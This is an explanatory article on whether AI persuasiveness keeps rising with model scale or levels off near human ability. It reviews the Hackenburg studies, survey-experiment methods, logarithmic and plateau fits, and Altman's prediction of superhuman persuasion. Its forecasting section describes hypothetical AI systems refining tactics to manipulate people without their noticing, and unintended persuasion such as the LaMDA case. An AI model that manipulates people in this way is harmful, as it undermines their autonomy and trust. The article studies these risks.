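# Does AI persuasiveness keep rising with scale, or level off near human ability?

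## The question and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change people's opinions or behaviour. Most research on it concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and then produce text of their own. An LLM can write a campaign leaflet or argue with many thousands of voters at once in chat windows. Many other abilities of LLMs have improved steadily as developers made the models larger. If persuasion does too, whoever controls the largest models will gain a growing influence over what people think. If it levels off, the largest models will be little better at persuasion than small, cheap ones.

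Two studies seem to conflict on whether AI persuasiveness keeps rising with scale or levels off near human ability. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested short political messages written by 24 LLMs and found the best commercial models barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's opinions more than world championship debaters did. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford led both studies, and they share several co-authors, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the difference.

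### Slope and level

Both results can be true, because they concern different quantities. The 2024 result is about the slope, or how much more persuasive a model becomes when its developer makes it larger. The 2026 result is about the level, or how persuasive a model is compared with a human attempting the same task. To see how much the two can differ, suppose researchers test two families of models, A and B, and measure how many points each model moves its audience on a scale from 0 to 100. Human persuaders move the audience by 6 points under the same conditions.

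| Size of the model (parameters) | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 billion | 9.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 billion | 9.4 points | 5.0 points |

Persuasiveness barely rises with model size in Family A, but even its smallest model beats the humans by half. Family B improves steeply with size, though its largest model is still less persuasive than the humans. If both trends continued, B would pass the humans at about 320 billion parameters and match an A model of the same size at about 28 trillion, some 280 times the size of the largest model in the table.

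The idea that persuasion will level off near human ability makes two claims, that it will level off and that the limit will be near human ability. Persuasion may instead level off far above human ability, or pass through the human range without slowing down. Human ability also depends on who is tested and how. In the 2024 experiment, the human benchmark was ten written messages, one per political issue, that earlier research had found persuasive. The 2026 benchmark was debaters who typed their arguments live to a stranger. Persuasion counts as superhuman if its effect exceeds that of the best humans tested under the same conditions, but that threshold can change as more people are tested.

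The two studies are also hard to compare directly. Participants in 2024 read a single text of 150 to 250 words and could not reply, whereas participants in 2026 chatted for a median of 14 minutes with models roughly two years newer. A higher level of persuasion in 2026 could come from the format or from the newer models, and comparing the two papers cannot show which.

### What "scale" can mean

"Scale" has at least three meanings in this literature. The 2024 study measured it by parameters, the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured it by effective compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training, which is the main training run in which a model learns to predict text. News reports and forecasts often just compare an older generation of models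 with a newer one.

Parameters and compute can rank the same models differently. Meta's Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B has 32 billion. But Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and Alibaba used 4 trillion, so their compute estimates are almost equal, at 7.2 × 10²³ and 7.7 × 10²³ operations. In nearly every row of the 2025 table that lists both quantities, compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and also trains it on more text, compute rises more than tenfold, so the same gain in persuasion looks smaller per tenfold increase in compute than per tenfold increase in parameters.

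Comparisons between model generations also reflect everything else the developer changed, above all post-training, which follows the main training run and shapes how a model behaves, for example by teaching it to hold a conversation. Post-training can change persuasiveness a great deal while scale stays the same. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they treat as equal in scale, and the later version moved opinions by 3.5 points more.

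This makes commercial models poorly suited to measuring a slope. If a company's newest model is both larger and more persuasive than its last one, the cause may be the extra size or a change in post-training, and outsiders cannot see which. Post-training can also make the effect of size look smaller, if a company trains its largest model to be cautious about politics. Companies also keep the sizes of many models secret. In the 2024 study, the team assumed 300 billion parameters as a low estimate for the two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, while unconfirmed reports put them above a trillion. If the reports are right, the same gain in persuasion came from a larger increase in size, and the true slope is flatter than the published one.

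Researchers get around part of the problem with open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They take unfinished models of many sizes and give them all the same post-training, which was 10,000 examples of instructions and answers in the 2024 study and 100,000 conversations in the 2025 one. Differences in persuasiveness among these models then have fewer possible causes. But this post-training falls well short of what a large company does to its own products, so the cleanest evidence on how persuasiveness changes with scale comes from models that are not the most capable.

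### A typical experiment

Researchers measure a model's persuasiveness by testing whether real people change their minds, because persuasion has no answer key like those used to check its mathematics. Most teams do so with an online survey experiment of roughly the same design.

Researchers usually recruit participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay; the 2026 study paid about £12 an hour. Participants read a consent form, give their age, gender and political leanings, and take a short test that screens out careless respondents. The software then randomly assigns each person a political statement, such as a proposal to change a tax or an immigration rule. In the 2025 study, participants rated their agreement on three items from 0 to 100, then explained their opinion in writing. The researchers averaged the three ratings. Researchers tend to pick issues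 on which average opinion is near the middle of the scale, because someone who already answers 95 can't agree much more.

The software then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which meets a persuader, or a control group, which does not. In the 2024 experiment, participants had a 75% chance of getting a message written by an AI, a 5% chance of getting one written by a human and a 20% chance of being in the control group. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups start out alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any difference between them at the end comes from the treatment, apart from chance variation.

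Treatment takes one of two forms. In a static-message experiment, the participant reads a text, typically of about 200 words. In a conversation experiment, the participant exchanges messages with an LLM whose hidden instructions tell it which position to argue for. In the 2025 study, conversations could run from 2 to 10 turns and lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average. Immediately after the treatment, participants answer the same rating questions again.

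Studies vary in how they measure persuasion. Participants in the 2024 message study gave only one rating, after the message, so the researchers compared groups without knowing each person's starting opinion. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, used a single question instead of several and hid it among questions on other topics, to keep people from sticking to their first answer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven eligible studies, which used 5-, 7- and 101-point scales as well as yes-or-no outcomes. Some of those studies asked only how effective people thought a message was, which doesn't show whether it changed their own opinions.

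Dropouts can also make the groups less alike, for instance if annoyed readers leave and patient ones stay. In the 2024 study, 0.52% of participants left after assignment, but the rate was 2.17% among those who read messages from the smallest model, probably because many of its messages made no sense. Losing eight people, as this study did, does no harm, but a large and uneven loss would bias the results.

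### From ratings to an effect

The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the treatment and control groups after treatment. It is measured in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the 0 to 100 scale.

In a hypothetical experiment, 2,000 participants are split evenly into two groups that both start at an average of 50. After a conversation with an AI, the treatment group averages 59. The control group, which had no conversation, averages 51, since people drift a little when they answer a question twice. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final averages, 59 − 51 = 8 pp, rather than the treatment group's full 9-point rise. This doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides, since the same effect could come from everyone moving 8 points or from one person in five moving 40. An effect in percentage points also differs from a relative gain. In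 the 2025 study, one set of instructions made models 27% more persuasive than another, with effects of 10.6 pp and 8.3 pp.

Another 2,000 people would not give exactly 8, so researchers attach a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Its width depends on how much individual answers scatter and on how many people take part. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, of 28 points. The standard error of the difference is then

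√(28²/1000 + 28²/1000) ≈ 1.25 pp,

and the interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side: 8 ± 2.5, written 8.0 pp [5.5, 10.5].

Much of the scatter comes from people's different starting views. A statistical model that adjusts for the first rating removes that part of the scatter, which can narrow the interval. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the remaining scatter falls from 28 to 16.8 points and the interval shrinks to [6.5, 9.5] with no extra participants. Without this adjustment, halving the interval's width takes four times as many people.

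These widths matter more for measuring the slope than the level. A thousand people on each side are enough to detect a gap of several points between an AI and a group of humans. But two models of different size may differ by a single point, and estimating that gap to within half a point would take about 8,700 people per model, using the numbers above. "No significant difference" between a large and a small model means only that the interval around the gap includes zero, and in a small experiment the true gap could still be a point or two. Fitting one line through the results of many models helps, because every participant contributes to the estimate of the slope. Even so, the 2024 study needed 25,982 participants and the 2025 study 76,977.

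### What the control group does

A control group may receive no treatment, as in the 2024 message study, where its members gave their opinion without reading any message. With such a group, the measured persuasive effect includes everything the treatment involves, including any effect of just spending ten minutes with a chatbot.

An active control gives participants a task that isn't meant to persuade them. The control participants in *DeliberationBench* (2026) chatted with the bot about travel, and those in the 2026 contest with human experts talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. The time spent, the novelty of the chatbot and any pleasant mood it leaves are then much the same in both groups, so the remaining difference is the effect of discussing the issue with a persuader. Part of that effect may be the participant's own thinking. *The AI's Poker Face* tried to separate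 this out by having control participants record a short statement of their own views. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the control group read one sentence on the topic, for instance that the penny should stay in circulation, with no argument for it.

A balanced chat about the same issue is a risky control. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that an LLM told to stay neutral can still shift people's preferences after a short exchange. The control chat would then act as a weak version of the treatment, and the measured persuasive effect would be too small.

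The choice of control group changes the ratio between two persuaders' effects but not the gap between them. Suppose that in the invented experiment an AI's audience ends at 59 and a human persuader's at 55. Against an idle control group at 50.5, the effects are 8.5 and 4.5 pp, so the AI is not quite twice as persuasive. Against a control group that has thought the issue through and ended at 52.5, the effects are 6.5 and 2.5 pp, so the AI is 2.6 times as persuasive. The gap is 4 pp in both cases because the control average cancels out. Gaps between persuaders within one experiment are therefore more robust than ratios, and more robust than comparisons of one study's AI with another study's humans. The control average also cancels out of the slope, as long as all the models are compared with the same control group.

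### Logarithmic relations

Once each model has a persuasive effect, researchers plot the effects against scale and look for a curve that fits. The curve that recurs in this field is logarithmic: each multiplication of scale by the same factor adds the same amount of persuasion. In symbols,

effect = a + b × log₁₀(scale),

where b is the gain from an order of magnitude, that is, from a tenfold increase. Let b be 2 pp and let a model with 1 billion parameters have an effect of 4 pp. A model with 10 billion then reaches 6 pp, one with 100 billion 8 pp and one with a trillion 10 pp. The first step costs 9 billion additional parameters and the last one 900 billion, for the same 2 pp.

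These points form a straight, rising line on a chart whose horizontal axis spaces 1, 10 and 100 billion equally. On an ordinary axis, they rise steeply at first, then level off until they look almost flat. The 2024 paper printed both charts side by side. A writer can describe the same result as "steady returns" or "sharply diminishing returns", depending on whether they think in multiples or amounts. Which description matters for forecasting depends on the pace of investment. As long as developers keep multiplying their compute at a constant rate, a logarithmic relation gives a constant gain per year, and when that growth slows, the gains slow too.

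Published slopes also come in different units. The 2024 study used the natural logarithm, where one step multiplies model size by about 2.72, and the 2025 study used base 10. A slope of 1 pp per natural-log step equals 2.3 pp per order of magnitude, so the slopes must be converted before they are compared. Even then, the 2024 slope refers to parameters and the 2025 slope to compute.

A logarithmic curve rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling. A saturating curve flattens into a plateau even when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, and further increases in size add nothing measurable. Persuasion measured on a rating scale that ends at 100 must eventually plateau, however capable the persuader. Over a limited range of model sizes, the two curves can fit the data about equally well. They differ noticeably only among the largest models, whose sizes are mostly estimates and whose developers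 each apply their own undisclosed post-training.

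## The prediction of superhuman persuasion and the arguments for a limit

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that such abilities could lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News).

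Altman predicts that AI will overtake people at persuasion well before it overtakes them at general intelligence. His prediction doesn't require persuasiveness to keep rising. He would still be right if it passed the best humans and then leveled off, but wrong if it leveled off at or below their ability.

Developers have disagreed about whether to track persuasion as a danger. OpenAI listed it among the tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, but removed it in the April 2025 revision. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

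### Why AI might overtake human persuaders

Altman gave no reasons in the post, but other writers had already given some. The main one is that persuasion provides fast feedback for training. A model improves at a task if it can attempt it many times and get a score for each attempt. For much valuable work the score comes slowly. For example, it may take a year to find out whether a business plan was any good. An attempt at persuasion lasts minutes, and the other person can say at once whether they changed their mind. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) estimates that at $20 an hour, $100 million buys 5 million hours of paid conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats, each ending with a score. The participants don't need the expertise required to check whether a model explained something correctly, because they only report whether they feel convinced.

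Altman's ordering follows fairly naturally from this. A system that makes plans lasting months has to learn from tasks that last months. Barnes thought a model could become a strong persuader by learning from conversations that last minutes to hours, imitating skilled humans at the start.

Kokotajlo (2020) had argued a year earlier in *Persuasion Tools* that a system doesn't need a person's general abilities to persuade, and that human persuaders fall well short of what is possible. He guessed that many tactics work only after someone has refined them on a particular kind of target, and that no human gets enough attempts to do this. He imagined a system that has learned from millions of conversations how to fluster people of a certain demographic about machine consciousness, sympathise, change the subject and return a week later with an argument for machine rights. In his invented figures,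 half of these people change their minds without noticing, compared with a usual success rate of 10%. Such a system would learn constantly from everyone it talked to, whereas past propagandists had to rely on weak, delayed feedback.

The weakness of this argument is that the easily collected feedback captures only people's immediate answers. Barnes conceded that what people say just after a conversation may differ from what they believe, and that evidence of lasting change is harder to collect. Training on this feedback rewards a model for changing immediate answers, which are also what most experiments measure. Such a model could therefore get superhuman results in a survey without being unusually good at changing votes.

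A model can also write many replies and send only the most persuasive, which Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, compare to a team of speechwriters whose client picks the best speech. Suppose the effects of a model's drafts follow a bell curve with an average of 8 pp and a standard deviation of 2 pp. The best of 10 drafts then averages 11.1 pp, the best of 100 averages 13.0 and the best of 1,000 averages 14.5, so each tenfold increase in drafts adds less than the one before. These figures assume that the software always recognises the best draft. If its predictions correlate with the true effects at only 0.3, the draft it picks out of 100 averages 9.5 pp. Most of the gain depends on predicting the audience well, and the obvious way to learn to do that is from large amounts of the feedback that Barnes described.

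AI systems also have the advantage of patience. Burtell and Woodside note that they do not tire, have no reputation to protect and can keep talking to people whom others find exhausting. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see them every few months, but an AI could check in as often as works best. Barnes thought a shortage of personal attention was the main limit on existing persuasion. No campaign can give each voter hours of conversation, and the friends and partners who do spend those hours probably influence people far more than campaigns do, though she noted that good data on this are hard to get. If she is right, an AI that is no better than a person in any single conversation could still shift opinions more over a year, which studies with one conversation per participant cannot test.

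Personal data is the remaining advantage. In a 2024 article on what he calls "hypersuasion", the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI can cheaply and constantly produce content tailored to individuals, who spend more and more of their lives online. McKenna, who finds Floridi alarmist, reads him in *Sophistry on Steroids* as expecting AI to become significantly more persuasive than humans. Barnes added that data might help because a persuader who knows what a belief rests on can target that basis. For instance, if someone opposes a policy because of one mistaken figure about its cost, correcting the figure will persuade them more than ten general arguments would.

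These authors had only weak evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Burtell and Woodside say that persuasion works best when it is personal, but they support this with a consumer survey in which 76% of customers were frustrated by recommendations that weren't personalised. The survey measured what shoppers like, not whether tailoring changes anyone's opinion.

Both of the early forecasters were less confident than Altman. Kokotajlo labelled his essay speculation, expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, and thought that defences against them would improve too. Barnes estimated the chances that three kinds of persuasive AI would become feasible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning:

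- 15% for an AI that can talk to a person who knows it may be lying and have even odds of becoming, for the next few days, the source they trust most.
- 30% for a companion that has even odds, after some months, of influencing someone's opinions as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.
- 30% for an assistant that has even odds of becoming the adviser someone trusts over their friends on questions they cannot check.

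She called the numbers "very made-up". The definitions are more useful than the probabilities because they require much more than a shift of several points on a rating scale. An AI could out-persuade every human in an experiment without meeting any of the definitions.

### Why there might be a limit

The case for a limit rests mostly on people's resistance to persuasion. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than is commonly thought. As McKenna summarises the argument, humans evolved to watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, which is one reason marketing and propaganda usually achieve little. Barnes accepted a version of this argument, in which ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have lost out, so evolution should have left few easy tricks for a persuader to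 find. McKenna infers that people may be persuadable only up to a point, and doubts that AI will ever be much better at persuasion than humans.

That last step assumes that skilled humans already get close to the limit. If they don't, AI could pass them before it meets the same resistance. Also, being alert to bad arguments and untrustworthy speakers gives people no particular defence against a speaker with better evidence. Someone who has found an assistant reliable on everyday facts, as in Barnes's scenario, would have reasonable grounds for trusting it on other things.

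It is also unclear how people's vigilance carries over to machines. Burtell and Woodside consider the lack of a body a disadvantage for AI persuasion, because people decide whom to trust partly from body language and manner of speech, and an AI cannot recommend a restaurant it has eaten in. People often distrust new technology, but they may also assume that a machine is more trustworthy than a person. Text chat, however, hides the hesitations and expressions that might give a human liar away.

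William McGuire, a social psychologist at Yale, offered a different reason for modest effects. From the 1960s onwards he described persuasion as a series of steps in which the audience has to notice a message, understand it, accept it, remember it and act on it. Each person has to complete every step, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the five steps succeeds half the time, about 3% of the audience completes them all. Even if everyone who understood the message accepted it, this would rise only to about 6%, since people would still overlook the message, misunderstand it or forget it.

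McGuire's chain suggests that persuasion will have larger effects in experiments than in ordinary life. Participants are paid for their attention, and those who answer straight afterwards have had no time to forget. That leaves understanding and acceptance, where a fluent and well-informed model is likely to be strongest. A large effect in such an experiment is compatible with McGuire's account but provides little evidence about the steps the experiment leaves out.

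The best-known measurements of how hard it is to persuade people come from political advertising. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 randomised experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, the advertisements only slightly changed opinions of the candidates and intentions to vote for them. The effects also varied little with who had paid for the advertisement, who watched it, whether it attacked or promoted a candidate, and when in the campaign it ran.

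That uniformity may matter more than the small average for whether persuasiveness keeps rising with scale. If different teams using different approaches all get about the same small effect, skill at making advertisements can't matter much, and a more capable AI would gain little by making them. Barnes got a similar impression from the literature. She found propaganda and misinformation effects of about 1 to 2 percentage points of vote share, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

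She also saw why this might not apply to AI. Most of the interventions that produced those small effects were themselves small, such as a few minutes of television a week. Advertisements are short, viewers can't answer back, and most voters have already made up their minds about presidential candidates. The advertising evidence is therefore a good reason to expect small and similar effects from short political messages, whoever writes them, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a ten-minute conversation on a policy the participant has barely considered.

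Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, attribute the limit mostly to people's habits. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news however widespread AI becomes, and lasting change in public opinion at scale to remain difficult. They think AI will matter more by making content and surveillance affordable for groups with few resources, and by letting governments that control its development build their preferred narratives into it. Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic Yet*, also cite the difficulty of mass persuasion as one reason commentators overestimated AI's influence on elections.

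These two papers conflict less with Altman's prediction than they seem to. An AI could be more persuasive than any human in one-to-one conversation even if few people had such conversations or the effects wore off before an election. Hackenburg and colleagues, who found AI more persuasive than expert humans, also name limited attention and pre-existing attitudes as constraints that AI does not obviously remove. Evidence from outside paid surveys is needed to judge how much exposure limits persuasion in practice.

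### What the arguments imply for slope and level

Few of these writers had scaling experiments in mind, so the expectations below are inferences from their arguments.

| Argument | Slope | Level against humans | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap feedback and choice among drafts | Large gains from training on persuasion; no firm expectation for model size | Above the best humans | Training on persuasion outcomes adds little |
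| Unlimited patience | Could be flat | Similar in one conversation, higher over months | Repeated contact adds nothing to the first conversation |
| Personal data | Rises if larger models make better use of the data | Above humans who lack the data | Tailored arguments do no better than generic ones |
| Human vigilance | Flattens | Near skilled humans | AI far ahead of the best humans on many topics |
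| McGuire's chain of steps | Diminishing gains from better arguments alone | Can be high in paid experiments, lower elsewhere | Effects in daily life as large as in experiments |
| Small advertising effects | Nearly flat for short messages | Near human-written messages | Short messages from newer models keep improving |
| Little exposure to politics | No expectation | Any level in a conversation, little change in public opinion | Large and lasting changes in public opinion caused by AI |

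The arguments for superhuman persuasion depend mainly on how developers train a model and how long people talk to it. Kokotajlo did expect progress in language modelling to help, but nobody making these arguments claimed that adding parameters would be enough. Finding that persuasiveness does not rise with model size would therefore be weak evidence against the arguments. A steep rise would not refute the case for a limit either, if all the models studied were still below human level.

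### What would make Altman's prediction true or false

Altman named two thresholds and a gap between them, and there is no agreed test for any of the three.

Burtell and Woodside worry about systems "more persuasive than 99% of humans", a threshold that about 80 million people would still exceed. Hackenburg (2026), in *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion*, presented the contests with championship debaters under the subtitle "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, judged AI to be "very good, but likely not superhuman". She was commenting on experiments from before those contests, and she pointed to cases where AI struggled, such as with well-known national candidates and in the highly polarised United States. She seems to have had a different standard in mind from Hackenburg, who asks whether AI beats people at the same task,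 because she also counts it against AI if the task stays hard for everyone.

Hackenburg and colleagues grant that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Barnes would use a higher standard, the most charismatic humans with plenty of time and information about their target, which would be slow to test.

The prediction also leaves open whether the persuasion has to be deliberate. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman explained why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that LaMDA, a language model he was testing for discriminatory language, was sentient, although Google did not intend to convince him of that. Experiments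 in which researchers instruct a model to argue for a position do not measure this kind of influence.

General intelligence is harder to define than persuasion because it covers many abilities, and a system may be far better than people at some and far worse at others. Barnes's rough practical marker for the relevant stage was an AI that can make plans lasting months across different fields and could, for example, do 90% of a chief executive's job. That is close to human breadth, and "superhuman" would presumably require more. She took "well before" to mean at least a year earlier.

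These choices make the prediction testable. It is true if AI out-persuades the best available humans on several kinds of task, in the same format and with the same time, and at least another year passes before any system surpasses the best humans at intellectual work in general, including long-term planning. It is false if general superiority arrives first or within that year, or if persuasion levels off at or below the level of the best humans while general ability surpasses them. Contests between AI and human persuaders provide evidence on the first condition, at least for typed conversation. Nobody can measure the full gap until some system passes the general threshold, but a lead of more than a year would already satisfy the prediction.

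## Experiments with single written messages

The claim that persuasiveness levels off as models grow comes mainly from one experiment with short political texts. Hackenburg and colleagues released it as a preprint in June 2024 and concluded that there was an "imminent ceiling" on what larger models could add. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) published the same experiment in PNAS as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, with extra analyses and more cautious wording. The experiment remains the most careful measurement of how the persuasiveness of a written message changes with model size, but its evidence that persuasiveness rises with size is much stronger than its evidence for a ceiling.

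### How the team isolated model size

The team collected 22 open models from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Models in the same family mostly share a design and were trained on similar text, so comparing small and large ones largely isolates the effect of size. The team also included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest commercial models of early 2024.

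A model fresh from pre-training is bad at following instructions and, when asked for an argument, may simply continue the request. To correct this, the team trained the 22 open models on the same 10,000 examples. A pilot with 2,325 participants had tested whether the choice of examples matters. It compared four versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, three that the team had trained on different public datasets and one that Meta had tuned with its own, far more extensive methods. Their persuasiveness did not differ significantly. Once a model has had some ordinary chat training, the choice of that training seems to matter little for the persuasiveness of a short text.

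Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of 10 policy issues, for 30 messages per model and 720 in all. The prompts for the three messages differed slightly in wording, in case a model responded oddly to one of them. Some positions lean conservative, such as requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, and others lean liberal, such as abolishing the electoral college. The prompts asked for a persuasive argument but gave no advice on technique and no information about the reader.

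The 25,982 participants were American adults, each of whom read at most one message. To assign AI-written messages, the software first picked one of four model size groups with equal probability and then a model within that group. The group of smallest models had fourteen models, so each had about 350 readers, while GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had about 2,400 each. About 1,300 people read a human-written message and 5,200 read nothing. All participants then answered four questions about the issue.

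### What a larger model added

The analysis had two stages. The team first estimated an effect for every message by comparing its readers with the control group for the same issue, adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge. These estimates are very noisy, since a message from a small model had only about a dozen readers. The second stage, a random-effects meta-analysis, pooled all 720 estimates, gave more weight to the precise ones and fitted a line:

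effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln(parameters) − average of ln(parameters)).

The random effects allow individual messages, models and issues to lie above or below the line, and the slope to differ between issues. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.07 to 7.48 percentage points for the first coefficient and 0.65 to 1.87 percentage points for the second. All numbers are the same in the preprint and the PNAS version.

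The second coefficient is the slope, so doubling the size adds about 0.9 percentage points (1.26 × ln 2) and a tenfold increase adds about 2.9 (1.26 × ln 10).

| Change in model size | Predicted gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0.9 pp | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Tenfold | 2.9 pp | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| From 7 billion to 300 billion | 4.7 pp | 2.4 to 7.0 |
| From 70 million to 300 billion | 10.5 pp | 5.4 to 15.6 |

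The slope held up when the team left out the smallest model, compared models only within families, or assumed that the two commercial models had more than a trillion parameters. A model's number of parameters predicted its persuasiveness far better than its number of training tokens did.

The team describes the first coefficient, 5.77 pp, as the effect of a model of average size, with 37.9 billion parameters, but this is probably a slip. The 37.9 billion matches the ordinary average of the 24 sizes, two-thirds of which comes from the two commercial models, at an assumed 300 billion each. The formula, however, subtracts the average of the logarithms, which corresponds to about 6 billion parameters. If 5.77 pp were the effect of a 37.9-billion model, the line would give the 70-million model an effect of −2.2 pp, meaning it drove readers away from the position it argued for. With a reference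 size of 6 billion, the smallest model's effect is about zero, which is more plausible for a model that wrote a lot of nonsense. The slope doesn't change, but the predicted effect of a 300-billion model rises from 8.4 pp to about 10.7 pp.

These gains fit poorly with the preprint's summary that the best models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller, since a gain of 2.9 pp is half the average effect. The summary fits direct comparisons between individual models better. Claude 3 Opus, for example, was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, although the gap on the fitted line between models of those sizes is 4.7 pp.

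Direct comparisons between models, however, are much less precise than the fitted line. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 28 points, the confidence interval for the difference between a model with 350 readers and one with 2,400 extends at least 3 points either way. The 14 small models each had so few readers that one or two would probably look as good as Claude 3 Opus by luck. The slope is a better guide to the average effect of size across the whole range, but it is less reliable at the top, where only four models had more than 40 billion parameters.

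The AI and human-written messages were about equally persuasive, and none of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages. But there were only ten human-written messages, so the human benchmark is only approximate. The team estimated that messages differ in true persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 3.42 percentage points, even after allowing for chance, the model and the issue. If human messages vary as much, another ten could easily have averaged a percentage point higher or lower.

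### Why the larger models did better

The team tested whether features of the messages predicted which models were more persuasive. Length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and shares of moral and emotional words were not significant predictors, but a cruder measure, the task completion score, was. Each message earned one point for being mostly legible, one for being about the assigned issue, and one for arguing the assigned side. Two researchers rated 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the judgements. GPT-4 matched the human ratings 96% of the time, so the team had it score every message.

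Models with an average score of 2 or less had no detectable effect on readers. Persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and both commercial models scored a perfect 3. When the score was added to the meta-analysis, the slope for model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while the score remained a significant predictor.

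For example, suppose a large model writes 30 on-topic arguments that each move readers by 9 points. A small model writes 20 arguments that are just as good and 10 texts that drift off topic and move nobody, so it averages 6 points. The 10 off-topic texts account for the whole 3-point gap, so model size explains none of it once the analysis controls for how often each model followed its instructions.

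On this account, larger models produce usable messages more reliably but don't argue better. That would also reconcile the slope with the direct comparisons. Persuasiveness would rise steeply with size among small models, which often fail to produce a usable message, and hardly at all among models that always produce one.

The team says that this explanation "should be held lightly", for good reasons. The analysis was exploratory, so the team had not committed to it before seeing the data. Task completion scores were not randomly assigned, and small models that wander off topic probably also know fewer facts and reason less well, so the score may partly reflect differences that nobody measured. Size and score also rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with only 24 models. A slope that is no longer significant after the adjustment could still be well above zero. A more direct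 check would compare only messages that met all three criteria and see whether those from larger models still persuade more.

### From a logarithm to a ceiling

The preprint inferred an imminent ceiling from a logarithmic relation, although a logarithm has no ceiling. If a ceiling lay near the top of the tested range, the gains per tenfold increase in model size should have shrunk there. The team tested for this by adding a squared and then a cubed term to the line, which would let it bend, but neither significantly improved the prediction. The test gave no evidence of a bend, though with so few large models it could have missed a moderate one.

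The preprint's argument for a ceiling rests on task completion. The commercial models already scored 3 out of 3, so a larger model cannot score higher. This implies a ceiling only if size helps solely through task completion. But the score measures only whether a message is legible, on topic and on the right side, so a dull argument with a weak example gets the same 3 as the best argument anyone could write. The large differences between messages suggest that those scoring 3 can still become more persuasive, since failed texts probably explain only some of the 3.42 pp spread. A model that reliably wrote messages one standard deviation better than average would gain more than the fitted line predicts for a tenfold increase in size, but it is unknown whether extra size would bring a model closer to that.

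The PNAS version's second argument for a plateau rests on a comparison of five curves fitted to the individual ratings. Two are S-shaped (logistic and log-logistic) and flatten into a plateau. A third, saturating growth, approaches its limit in a different way. The other two, the plain logarithm and a power law, never stop rising. The log-logistic curve fitted best by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Its lead over the logarithm was 9 points, substantial by common rules of thumb, but only 1.5 by the stricter Bayesian criterion. The team also left out each language model in turn and predicted its result from the others. The average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the logarithm. These results favour a plateau only slightly, and the team had not planned this comparison in advance either.

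The choice of curve matters a great deal outside the tested range. According to the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 pp more. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this with a power law, which could add as much as 5 pp, and note that the difference between 1 and 5 points can decide elections. But their preregistered line, which is logarithmic in model size, also predicts large further gains when extended, adding 2.9 pp at 3 trillion parameters and 5.8 pp at 30 trillion. The comparison is rough, because the team fitted the five curves to individual ratings, where the largest models count for more, and the line to message effects. Even so, the case for a ceiling rests on the exploratory log-logistic curve, since the preregistered line has none.

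The sizes of the commercial models are unknown, however. If they had 1.7 trillion parameters, the figure in unconfirmed reports, the S-shaped curves fit even better, with leads of 15 to 25 points on the Akaike criterion.

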